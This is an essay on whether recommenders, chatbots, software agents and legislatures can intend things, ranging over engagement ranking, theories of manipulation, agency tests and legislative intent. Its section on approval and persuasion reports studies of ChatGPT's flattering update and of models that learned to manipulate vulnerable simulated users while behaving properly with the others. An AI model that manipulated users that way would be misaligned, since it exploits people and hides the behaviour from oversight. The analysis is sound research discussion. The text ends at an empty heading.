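The simplest recommender sorts items by the predicted chance of a click, but most large platforms predict more than that. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, note that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video. A platform can combine such predictions in a single score, for example

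*S* = *w*₁P(click) + *w*₂P(reply) + *w*₃E[minutes watched],

where engineers choose the weights *w*, and show the items with the highest *S* first.

Suppose people have clicked on furious headlines 8 times in every 100 displays and on calm ones 5 times. After training on these clicks, the network predicts probabilities of about 0.08 and 0.05, so the furious posts rank higher. The network only has to detect the wording to do this. It doesn't need to represent the reader's anger or her resolution to spend less time online. If she clicks because she can't help it, the ranking exploits a weakness that the network doesn't represent. The next round of training uses clicks on the posts the ranking displayed, so calm posts that nobody saw have little chance to catch up.

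Carroll, Chan and colleagues (*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, 2023) find it plausible that clickbait and angry posts spread partly for this reason. They add that the habits of people who write and share posts probably contribute too. Companies have had to demote such posts, which suggests the ranking was promoting them.

A click predictor deals with one display at a time. A reinforcement-learning recommender rewarded for total watch time over several weeks can also gain by changing the user. It might steer her into a long video series that she continues because of the hours she has already put in, or narrow her tastes, making them easier to predict. Trial and error may be enough to produce this behavior too. If getting users to start a series led to more watching, the policy does it more often. However, a recommender that learned how viewers respond and searched for the best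 sequence of videos would have to represent their reactions, and it would be a better candidate for having an aim.

### Company, score, training and policy

When people say that the app wants attention, they could mean the company, the training objective, the training process or the policy that picks the next video.

The company is the easiest case. Its managers choose watch time as the score because advertising income depends on it, and when they adopt a plan to raise watch time, they intend, in the ordinary sense, to raise it. They need not intend the methods the network ends up using. An engineer who asked for more watch time, for example, may never have thought about angry headlines.

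The training objective is a formula and can't want the results it defines as better. It sets the standard for judging results, just as the rules of golf make a lower score better.

The training process at least responds to changes in people's behaviour. If people lost interest in furious headlines, it would soon lower their predicted clicks. Engineers are often part of this process, since they retrain the system, adjust its settings and keep the version that does best. Carroll and colleagues warn that this outer loop may favour profitable long-term strategies even when each round of training is based only on short-term results.

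The deployed policy is the part that interacts with the user, and probably what she means by "the app". In the simple design, it consists of a fixed predictor and a sorting rule. A feed can keep its tendency after everyone has dropped the aim behind it. If the company gave up advertising but forgot to switch off the server, the policy would keep promoting furious headlines even though nobody at the company still wanted the clicks.

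### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Users often describe such feeds as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation by machines vary along four dimensions:

- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so would raise its reward, or lower its penalty, in training.
- **Intent.** The system influences them as part of a systematic pattern that serves some objective, not by accident.
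- **Covertness.** People are unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm.** The influence leaves them worse off. This is hard to establish, since people also change without any recommender and disagree about which changes are bad.

They define a system as intending a behaviour if one can understand it as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour impacts some objective". They say this makes no claim about machine minds or moral status. The definition does not require the system to feel anything or resist reconsidering its plans, but it does exclude accidents. For example, a recommender trying out videos at random may pick one that harms a viewer in a way she doesn't notice. Even if training would reward that choice, a single random pick is not part of a plan. A system may also have an incentive and never act on it,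 for example because it had too little data to discover what would work.

Whether a system fits the definition depends largely on how one reads "can understand it as". One can describe a click predictor as choosing videos for the sake of clicks, but, as with the thermostat, this tells us nothing more than that it sorts them by predicted clicks. A recommender that compares possible sequences of videos by their likely effect on watching fits the definition better.

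Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Daniel Susser and his colleagues, whose definition Carroll and colleagues quote, hold that a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. On that view, a feed without intentions cannot manipulate anyone, although a company can use it to do so. Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator intend to achieve some aim, and allows that he may be merely reckless about how he achieves it.

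The philosopher Michael Klenk holds that indifference is enough for manipulation. A manipulator, in his view, picks methods without caring whether they show people any reason to do what he wants. A car salesman who truthfully praises the brakes would be manipulating his customer if he would have said anything else that worked just as well.

This description fits a click predictor, which has no input that records whether a post is worth reading. But nobody calls a falling rock manipulative, though it also takes no account of people's reasons. Indifference therefore seems to matter only in something that is already steering people towards a result and could have taken their reasons into account. A company that raises watch time without asking whether users are glad they watched meets both conditions. Someone can therefore accept Klenk's view, call the feed manipulative, and still think that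 only the people who run it want anything.

### A recommender with three kinds of video

Ward and colleagues give a small example to which their fixed-outcome test can be applied. A user is equally likely to be in the mood for comedy or drama, and a recommender knows which. It can show her a comedy, a drama or something addictive. She watches anything addictive and anything that suits her mood, and turns off everything else. The recommender's utility is 1 if she watches and 0 if she does not.

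If the recommender always shows addictive videos, the user always watches, and its expected utility is 1. If it always showed comedy, she would watch half the time, and its expected utility would be ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. But if she were certain to watch whenever she was in the mood for drama, whatever was on, always showing comedy would yield ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, which is as good as the addictive policy. The recommender therefore shows addictive videos with the intention of getting her to watch.

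This result depends on comparing the addictive policy with constant comedy. A helpful policy that matches each video to her mood also yields 1, so the addictive policy has no advantage over it that an intended outcome could explain. Under the test, the helpful policy also has the same intention as the addictive one, because it too beats constant comedy only by getting her to watch when she wants drama. Any difference between serving her well and exploiting her must therefore lie in the means used to get her to watch.

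Ward and colleagues do not model how addictive videos work, but their example is easy to extend. Suppose an addictive video gives the user a craving, which makes her watch whatever is on, and she loses sleep afterwards. The recommender still gets utility only from her watching.

| Certain to happen when she wants drama | Always addictive | Always comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| She watches | 1 | 1 |
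| She has the craving | 1 | 1 |
| She loses sleep | 1 | 0.5 |

If the craving were guaranteed whatever the recommender showed, comedy would serve it as well as addictive videos, so the recommender intends the craving as a means. Guaranteeing the lost sleep would make no such difference, so the lost sleep is a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car when Bob burned down his garage. If tiredness left the user too listless to close the app, the lost sleep would become a means too.

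The table is based on the assumption that the recommender values watching and believes that cravings cause it, which is uncertain for a real system. A network that has learned only that videos with certain features get longer viewing has no belief about cravings, so it may repeatedly produce them without intending to.

### If the attention were guaranteed

In the behavioural version of the test, an experimenter makes the user's attention certain, for example by paying the user to watch whatever appears for the rest of the evening, and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. A fixed predictor still receives the same facts about the user and the same list of videos, so it returns the same probabilities and the sorting rule puts the videos in the same order. The system keeps showing furious headlines even though they no longer affect whether the user watches. A planning agent with information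 about the payment would gain nothing from those headlines, and would stop showing them if they took even slightly more resources to show than the alternatives.

But engineers may soon retrain the predictor. If every user had to watch everything and the engineers kept retraining on the new logs, the predicted chance of watching would climb towards 1 for every video, and the order of the feed would become more or less arbitrary. The recommender's behaviour would then change, so whether it passes the test depends on whether retraining is something it does or something people do to it.

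Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, face the same choice in their definition of an agent. On their proposal, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and slides the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

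0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.3. Now make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. The two figures change places, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will set off to the left in order to end up on the right. This adaptation is the evidence that it goes where it goes for the sake of the cheese. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, since it would not change if the pipe were wider.

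Thermostats and trained networks are harder to classify. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. A designer who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They likewise conclude that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but the learned policy usually isn't, because once its weights are fixed it does not respond to changes in the effects of its actions.

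This matters for attempts to build a harmless recommender. In 2021 Tom Everitt, who later worked on *Discovering Agents*, and other colleagues suggested scoring a recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than on her actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing her opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the model comes from. Engineers usually build such models from records of past users' behaviour. If recommendations changed people's opinions in a different way, those records would differ, and so would the model and the policy trained on it. On this reading, the system as a whole still influences its users in a goal-directed way.

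There is some reason to count retraining as the system's own adaptation, since it draws on what happened when the system acted, as a person's learning does, and may run every night without anybody deciding that it should. But the same procedure would optimise for shorter visits just as readily if an engineer changed the score, so it is hard to find anything in it that favours watching. The policy, logs and retraining together do adjust the system's behaviour towards watching, so the case for saying that the whole system wants attention, in a thin sense, is much stronger than the case for saying so of the part that chooses tonight's videos.

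Rapid personalisation does not show that a feed intends to capture attention. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used automated accounts with different interests to watch TikTok's "For You" feed. The feed strongly amplified videos that matched an account's interests, typically within the first 200 videos, and the accounts saw fewer new hashtags as amplification increased. A predictor with fixed weights could do the same if its inputs included the account's recent viewing, though the result may look like pursuit to a user. Kenton and colleagues ask instead whether the feed would change if showing someone more dog videos affected her differently. The accounts in the audit were software, so the feed personalised its videos even though there was no person whose attention it could capture.

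### What people click on and what they say they value

A feed that maximised engagement would be serving people if they endorsed everything that held their attention. Milli and colleagues tested this assumption with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then mixed the two sets together and asked the user about every tweet.

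Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, a unit based on how much the ratings vary, but they rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 higher) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 higher). Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than without it, so the ranking kept them there partly by showing them tweets they would rather not have seen.

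What people say they value is not a neutral standard either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, the result was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's selection. But the drop in partisanship and hostility was almost entirely due to fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side.

Later, smaller studies suggest the same. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Participants considered a feed they put together for an imaginary person more satisfying and of higher quality than one that maximised engagement. Kim and colleagues excluded anyone whose clicks matched their stated preferences, so the study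 cannot show how common the mismatch is. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants compared a baseline feed with one built from an interview about what they wanted to see. They preferred the interview-based feed 48 per cent of the time and the baseline 29 per cent, and had no preference in the rest.

These studies support the claim that engagement ranking, at least sometimes, gives people things they do not endorse. They have little bearing on whether anything in the ranking wants attention, because a fixed predictor and a planner trying to capture attention could have picked the same ten tweets for a user's feed.

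### Approval and persuasion

Chatbots raise the problem in a different form, because developers train many of them on people's approval of their answers. Carroll and colleagues argued in 2023 that such training rewards whatever wins approval, including tricks. For instance, an authoritative tone may lead raters to approve a false answer. At that stage, little measurement supported this argument about incentives.

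In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it excessively flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the influence that kept flattery in check. In a separate study, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest.

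This is closer to aiming at someone than promoting furious headlines is. A model that treats the vulnerable 2 per cent differently must respond to signs of vulnerability, so it has at least some state that tracks them. It could still have learned only a set of habits, such as agreeing with anyone who writes in a certain way. One could test this by telling the model that the user has already given her final rating and cannot change it. If the model had been flattering her to get the rating, it should stop. If it continued, the flattery would look more like a disposition that approval had strengthened, as reward strengthened the first CoinRun agent's tendency to run to the end of the level.

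The most thorough measurements of persuasion come from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had AI systems and human persuaders hold typed conversations with strangers about British policy, and measured the strangers' agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters. In a separate experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

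The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

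All this is strong evidence of influence, at least in text and among people paid to take part in a study. But the researchers had instructed the systems to persuade, so the aim came from them. The debaters had the clearest reason to want to win, since they were competing for prizes of up to £1,000, but they persuaded people less. A system can outdo them by supplying more claims per minute without finding a particular reader's weak points or caring whether she changes her mind. A better test of whether a system wants something would be to leave out the instruction and see whether it argues for something anyway, and whether it stops once the reader says she agrees.

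### Caring about the result

Even a system that passed all these tests would want things only in the thin sense of favouring an outcome and working towards it. Someone who hopes her daughter will win a race, besides trying to help, watches the clock, is delighted or disappointed at the end, and may think about the race for days.

The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that are rooted to the ground and cannot act, but hope for sunshine and feel disappointed when it rains. Their wanting consists entirely of such feelings. If such creatures are possible, then trying to get something, which Anscombe called the "primitive sign" of wanting, is only a sign of wanting it and not necessary for it. A recommender would be their opposite, since it works towards an outcome but, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing when the outcome occurs.

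The word "satisfied" can hide the difference because it has two senses. A desire is satisfied when the desired thing happens, whereas a person is satisfied when she notices that it has happened and is content. GPT-4's goal of making a user say "banana" was satisfied in the first sense when he said it, and the model moved on. Nothing in the dialogue suggests that the model was satisfied in the second sense.

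Another philosopher, Timothy Schroeder, gives a richer account that ties desire to learning rather than feelings. Roughly, to want something is to represent it in a way that makes it count as a reward, so that getting it changes what one tends to do. On an account like this, a recommender comes closer to wanting in training than in use. During training, the difference between predicted and actual reward changes its weights, but once the weights are fixed, success and failure no longer affect them.

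A phone left playing in a drawer would distinguish a system that cares about attention from one that only earns its score from minutes played. The system that earns its score from minutes played would count the drawer the same as an attentive viewer, just as the sleeping user counted in one of Ward and colleagues' variations on their example. A system that cared about attention would look for signs that somebody was there, and it would treat an hour in the drawer as a failure even though the score had gone up. Some video services do pause to ask whether anyone is still watching, but people at the company added that question because they had their own reasons for wanting to know.

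## What lawmakers intend, and how a legislature compares with a machine

Courts regularly ascribe intentions to bodies that have no brain or feelings of their own. In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed voluntary affirmative action by a private employer, although the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination "against any individual because of his race". The Court reasoned that Congress had intended the Act to help non-white Americans. Poslajko (2025), in *Legislative Intent and the Hard Problem of Content*, cites the case as an example of an intention ascribed to a legislature outweighing the literal wording. If Congress can intend things in the sense that a person does, an intention does not need a single mind to hold it, and one common reason for denying that machines have intentions fails. But many lawyers and philosophers deny that Congress intends anything.

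### "They" or "it"

Max Radin, an American law professor, argued in 1930 that several hundred legislators will hardly ever have the same situations in mind when they pass a bill. Suppose a legislature bans lorries from city centres. One member votes for the ban because of the noise and another because of the fumes. A third obeys her party, and a fourth is repaying a colleague who supported his own bill. A court later has to decide whether the ban covers electric lorries, which are quiet and have no exhaust. None of the four ever thought about them. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, calls this absence of any intention the "no mind" problem, to distinguish it from the "many minds" problem of combining different intentions.

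Members often don't know the full text of a bill. Collins and Tan point out in *Legislative Intent and Agency* that drafters and a few legislators often write a statute, and that the other members may have no views on its details that anyone could count.

Ronald Dworkin, in *Law's Empire* (1986), doubted that anyone could say what counts as a legislature's intention. A member may hope that judges will apply the ban to electric lorries but expect that they won't, and it is unclear which attitude is her intention. It is also unclear whether to include members who voted against the bill, or the president who signed it. Dworkin argued that people can answer such questions only by using political views about what makes legislation legitimate. A judge who claims to have found the legislature's intention has therefore made a political choice about whose attitudes count, and which ones.

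In 1999 Jeremy Waldron compared a legislature to a voting machine. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Nature of Legislative Intent* explains that, in his model, a statute is the output of a process rather than an agent's choice. After amendments from several sides, the final text may be one that no member would have written.

Kenneth Shepsle, a political scientist, supplied the slogan that Congress is a "they", not an "it", in the title of a 1992 article. He relied on a result about majority voting. Suppose three members are choosing between a full ban on lorries, a night-time ban and a toll, and they rank the options as follows:

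- Ana: full ban, night-time ban, toll.
- Ben: night-time ban, toll, full ban.
- Carla: toll, full ban, night-time ban.

Suppose three members vote on a full ban, a night-time ban and a toll. The full ban beats the night-time ban by two votes to one, the night-time ban beats the toll, and the toll beats the full ban. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the option she saves for last always wins. The law may then reflect the order of the votes more than anything the members jointly preferred. Shepsle called legislative intent a "self-contradictory expression".

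This scepticism is widespread. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds it among legal realists, followers of Dworkin and textualists, who want judges to keep to the words of the statute. They agree that Congress has no intention about most of the hard questions that reach the courts, but disagree about how judges should decide those questions. The Australian High Court has called legislative intention "a fiction which serves no useful purpose" (Lincoln's Inn, *In Defence of Legislative Intention*, 2020).

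These arguments are strong against the view that a legislature's intention is the sum of its members' intentions, but weaker against the claim that a legislature has an intention at all. *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* dismisses "cheap intent skepticism" on the ground that groups like Congress do act and make decisions. Shepsle's cycle doesn't prevent them from doing so. A man whose preferences among three restaurants form a cycle can still pick one and book a table, and he then intends to eat there. On Bratman's view, intentions exist partly to settle what preferences leave open.

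### Three members and two conditions

A group's judgements raise another difficulty for group intentions. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla sit on a committee that has agreed to ban lorries if and only if lorries cause most of the pollution and shops can get their deliveries another way.

| | Lorries cause most of the pollution | Shops can get deliveries another way | Ban lorries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
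| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the committee is not. Write *p* and *q* for the conditions and *r* for the ban. By majority vote, the committee accepts

*p*, *q*, *r* ↔ (*p* ∧ *q*) and ¬*r*,

which cannot all be true. Only Ana accepts both conditions, although each condition has two supporters. This need not be a rare accident. If each member decided about each condition by tossing a fair coin, there would be 64 equally likely patterns of votes, and 6 of them, or about 9 per cent, would produce the contradiction.

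The contradiction is especially awkward for an interpretationist, because someone who knew the committee's votes on the two conditions would predict a ban, while someone who knew only its vote on the ban would conclude that it had rejected one of the conditions.

### Intending to enact the text

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended a minimal account of legislative intention. In his essay *Intention in Interpretation*, he held that a member who votes for a bill need only intend that its text become law, with the meaning that readers will give it under the conventions of their legal culture. She can intend this without reading the bill, because she knows how to find out what it means. Similarly, a tenant who signs a lease without reading it can intend to be bound by its terms. Raz thought that giving lawmakers authority would make little sense if they had no control over what law they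 made, and that this minimal intention is enough to give them control.

This answers the objection about unread bills and doesn't require members to share a motive. It helps a court less with new cases, because the answer depends mostly on the conventions of language. If people in 1970 used "lorry" for any large goods vehicle, the ban covers electric ones, whatever the members were worried about. If usage was unclear, the members' minimal intention does not settle whether the ban covers them.

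Richard Ekins, a legal scholar at Oxford, thinks a legislature intends more than this. As Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?* explains his account, members of a group can have *interlocking* intentions, where each intends to carry out a plan partly because the others do, and their detailed plans fit together. Priya and Jonas might plan to walk to the same mountain hut. She flies and he takes the train, but each goes because the other is going. Legislators similarly share a standing plan for making law, which includes the rule that a majority vote decides. When a bill passes, the legislature intends what the bill sets out to do. The New Rambler's *The Best of All Possible Congresses* finds persuasive Ekins's reply that sceptics were wrong to look for a way to add intentions together.

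The standing plan explains how members who voted against the ban can belong to a body that intends it. If a party of walkers votes on where to spend the night, those who wanted the other hut still walk to the one that won. But a legislature may contain people who take their seats in order to obstruct it. Ekins attributes to every member an intention to make law for the common good, and Collins and Tan object that some may have no such intention. They also question his view that a bill means what a reasonable sole legislator, attending to the context, would be likely to intend. This imaginary legislator would probably have a view about electric lorries, but they ask what connects that view with the actual legislature.

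### Procedures that keep a group consistent

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit conclude from the voting paradox that a group that wants to be consistent needs a procedure that sometimes departs from the majority view. The committee could vote only on the two conditions and let the decision follow, but it would then ban lorries although two of its three members oppose the ban. It could vote only on the ban, but then it would have no agreed reasons to offer. Or it could hold a trial vote, notice the contradiction and discuss which of its judgements to give up.

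The first of these procedures can commit a group to something that no member accepts. Suppose the ban requires all three of its conditions to be met, and Ana, Ben and Carla each reject a different one. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the committee bans lorries even though all three members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit hold that a group can be an agent in its own right if its procedures keep its attitudes consistent. On their view, the group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes as a whole but need not match them on any particular question.

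List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, says that an intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on the two together. He also argues that some groups are literally agents. Economists explain what firms do by ascribing goals to them, and scholars of international relations do the same for countries. If they can't explain this behavior otherwise, they have a provisional reason to think that firms and countries really have goals. The people who happen to be on a street at noon do not form an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing.

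Whether legislatures are organised well enough to have intentions is debatable. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees with the sceptics that Congress has no intentions, but his reason is that Congress lacks a corporation's structure of delegation, not that members' intentions are hard to combine. A company's board can leave the details of a plan to a manager, whose decisions then count as the company's own.

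Collins and Tan think a legislature can intend things. They distinguish it from its current members, since it continues to exist when members die or lose elections. They say it has a *rational point of view*, which is a set of connected commitments, and that the intention behind a statute depends on how the statute fits with those commitments. If the legislature that banned lorries has also passed laws to protect pedestrians from heavy vehicles, that is a reason to think it intended to keep out electric lorries too, even if no member saw the connection.

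Poslajko replies that legislatures are too simple to have states with content of their own, and recommends treating their intentions as constructions or fictions. This objection has some force. Collins and Tan require a large web of commitments to give an intention a definite content. A statute book is large, but drafters and judges make many of the connections between statutes. Collins and Tan's view requires the legislature to have already settled the matter when it passed the bill, which is doubtful if a judge makes the connection for the first time in a lawsuit.

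### Social and electronic hardware

List regards group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence. A human agent runs on biological hardware and a robot on electronic hardware, while a company or a court runs on people who follow rules. He uses the computer scientist Rohit Parikh's term "social software" for procedures, such as voting systems, that work like computations. Waldron compared a legislature to a machine to deny that it was an agent, whereas List uses the same comparison to argue that both can be agents.

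List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues, much as Cappelen and Dever do, that a correct description at one level doesn't make a description at a higher level false. This is a reply to a sceptic who might say that a legislature is only people raising their hands and that a language model is only arithmetic. List treats the success of explanations that mention aims as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett holds that agency consists in that success.

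If a legislature has intentions because its procedures give it connected beliefs and goals that guide what it does, then a machine's lack of a single mind is not enough reason to deny that it has intentions, since a parliament has no single mind either. The machine might still lack intentions for other reasons, such as having no stable goals, but that would need to be investigated.

Someone who finds this unacceptable can insist that legislative intentions depend on the minds of the members, as Raz and Ekins hold. Members understand the words they vote on, or could if they read them, and they know that they are making law. A machine has no members, and List himself points out that people make up a group, while a machine's designers only cause it to be as it is. On this view, even if Congress has intentions, that is no reason to think ChatGPT does.

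A third position is that neither legislatures nor machines have intentions, though talking as if they do is a useful fiction. A philosopher could also consistently hold that a language model has a better claim than Congress to states with content, by accepting both Poslajko's argument and Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence about representations. Poslajko objects that legislatures are too simple, and this objection does not obviously apply to a language model, whose states concern almost everything people write about.

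The source of the content differs too. The words "No lorries" get their meaning from English, as a language model's sentences do. But if the members of a legislature have original intentionality, as nearly everyone accepts that people do, then there are also people who mean something by the statute. Whatever content a model's own states have comes from training, and those states do not include its designers' thoughts. Raz's minimal intention suggests a modest analogy. A coding agent that writes a command to delete a file may represent the fact that the software will run it, and may be able to look up what the command does, which would be a limited counterpart to knowing that one is making law.

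### An embryo nobody had foreseen

In 1990 the British Parliament banned creating or keeping human embryos outside the body without a licence. It defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". At the time, nobody knew of any other way to make one. In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep by replacing the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with one from an adult cell. An anti-abortion campaigner then argued that the ban did not cover human embryos made this way, because no fertilisation had taken place, and that scientists could therefore clone them without a licence.

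The High Court agreed with him in 2001, but in 2003, in *Quintavalle*, the House of Lords held unanimously that the Act did apply. Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament had wanted to regulate all live human embryos outside the body, and had mentioned fertilisation to fix when the rules began to apply. He recognised a limit to such reasoning, writing that judges may not apply a law about dogs to cats, but may apply it to animals that are regarded as dogs now, even if nobody regarded them as dogs when Parliament passed it.

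In 1990, as far as anyone knew, "live human embryo" and "embryo produced by fertilisation" referred to the same things. Similarly, the coin was always at the end of the level while the first CoinRun agent was in training. When embryos could be produced without fertilisation, the judges asked what the restriction was for. The agent, by contrast, still ran to the end of the level when the coin was somewhere else. Getting the coin was the training procedure's objective, and the agent had no way to consult that objective when a case was in doubt.

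The same could happen with rules of conduct. List describes a self-driving car that learns from thousands of traffic situations, each paired with the morally desirable response, and extends the pattern to new ones. The car might learn to slow down for yellow jackets rather than road workers, just as the litter robot might look for green things rather than bins. It could then fail to slow down for a worker in a grey coat, because it would be responding to the jacket rather than the purpose of the rule. List notes that a system trained this way is harder to check for reliability in advance than one with explicit rules.

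This contrast favours Parliament too much, because it was judges who applied Parliament's purpose to cloned embryos in 2003. A closer counterpart to Parliament and the courts would be the agent together with engineers who notice that it is ignoring the coin and retrain it on levels with coins in many places. A language model that has the text of the 1990 Act can also do part of the judges' work, by arguing from the Act's purpose to the case of a cloned embryo, much as Lord Bingham did. But the purpose it applies is Parliament's, so this doesn't show that the model would treat its own training objective as something to interpret.

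### Keeping an aim, changing it and answering for it

A statute remains in force until a legislature repeals it, even after everyone who voted for it has died. Because repeal requires another vote, the statute also resists reconsideration, as Bratman thought intentions should. But some of this persistence is only inertia. An obsolete law can survive because nobody has found time to repeal it, just as a forgotten server can keep promoting angry headlines. A trained network's dispositions persist in this way by default. An agent that kept its aim when an attractive alternative came up would show something closer to commitment, but usually only for the length of a task.

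A legislature can also change its own aims. Parliament learned that its law might have a gap, and within weeks of the High Court's ruling in 2001 it debated and passed a separate Act against placing a cloned human embryo in a woman. It could instead have voted to permit cloning. An agent built from a language model can abandon a plan in its notes when the plan fails, but changing what it learned in training normally requires its developers to change the weights, and they may do so for their own purposes. Voters also change a legislature from outside by replacing its members, but the new members must use the legislature's own procedures to change the law.

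When a minister introduces a bill, she gives reasons for it in public, and her opponents can attack them before the vote. Those reasons may not explain why anyone voted as they did, because members make bargains and conceal their motives, but people can still hold the government to them later. A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what caused its answer. List mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka to give robots an "ethical black box" that records their sensor readings and internal states, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Investigators could use this record to check a robot's stated reasons against what happened inside it, which no one can do for four hundred legislators. The record would be evidence of what caused an action, but it would not commit the robot to the reasons it gave.

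Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if others can challenge its actions with reasons and it can respond to them. Members of a legislature answer to journalists, colleagues and voters, and through these members the legislature as a whole can admit that a law was unjust and repeal it. List leaves open whether an organisation that responds through its members is responsive only second-hand, because he cares that the body as a whole responds to reasons, by whatever mechanism. By that standard a machine could be conversable too. A test would have to look at whether a user's objection changed the machine's conduct, because a chatbot's apology means little if the model does the same thing in its next conversation.

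List proposes that regulators require any machine that makes high-stakes decisions either to be fit to be held responsible or to have legal representatives who take full responsibility. A fit machine would be able to judge its options morally, know enough to do so and control what it does. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, considers moral competence too demanding a requirement on technical grounds, and argues that a machine's quality can be checked in other ways. It adds that transferring responsibility to others works only if there is an independent case for holding them responsible.

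## What users intend when they act through a machine

Judges had to decide whether Parliament's law on embryos covered a kind of embryo that nobody in Parliament had thought of. People who give instructions to software agents leave similar gaps, and the software often fills them before anyone can object. *Agents Aren't Agents* says that users of agents "delegate outcomes, not just clicks", whereas someone who books a flight on a website picks the date, the fare and the luggage herself.

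### A cheap flight to Oslo

Suppose Priya, planning a walking holiday in Norway, types "Book me a cheap return flight to Oslo for my week off". She intends more than she typed. She means to arrive fit to walk and to bring her boots, but she hasn't thought about insurance.

The agent's software combines Priya's sentence with text she never sees, including standing instructions from the company that runs the agent. The language model reads this and writes a working goal in its notes: "London to Oslo, 6–12 July, one adult, lowest fare." It finds two airlines with the same fare, fills in one airline's form and pays. Priya now has a non-refundable ticket for a 6 a.m. flight, no luggage allowance for her boots, and travel insurance she did not ask for.

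To find out whose intention an addition carries out, it helps to ask whose change of mind would have changed it.

| What the agent added | What would have changed it | Whose intention it carries out |
|---|---|---|
| The dates, from Priya's calendar | Priya moving her week off | Priya's |
| The lowest fare, at the cost of sleep and luggage | Priya explaining what she meant by "cheap" | Priya's, but only in part |
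| The choice between the two airlines | The company giving up its commission from one of them | The company's |
| The insurance | The airline unticking a box on its form | The airline's |
| The non-refundable ticket | Perhaps only different training | Nobody's, or the agent's own |

Priya wanted to save money, but she never weighed £20 against a night's sleep, so the early flight carries out an intention she had only in outline. The company's influence is harder for her to see. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that the user shapes what an agent does, but so do the people who train the model, host it and build products around it, and that developers' instructions override users' for reasons of safety and security. The agent may even belong to the seller. In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks Alaska Airlines' agent for a flight from San Francisco to Seattle under $300. The agent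 serves the customer's interests, but the customer is at best an outside party dealing with the airline.

The non-refundable ticket is the hardest addition to attribute to anyone's intention. Suppose the agent noted that a refundable ticket cost £40 more, and would have bought the refundable one if the prices had been equal. An interpretationist can then say that the agent intended the saving as a means of carrying out the request. If the agent simply took the first option on the page, nobody may have intended the ticket to be non-refundable. On Searle's view, the agent intends nothing in either case.

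If the agent shows Priya a summary before paying, and she reads it and confirms, she intends to buy that ticket, even if the agent suggested it. If she confirms without reading, she is like the legislator in Raz's account who votes for a bill without reading it. She intends to accept whatever the page contains, but she does not intend to buy insurance, and would have unticked the box if she had noticed it.

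### The user and the agent compared

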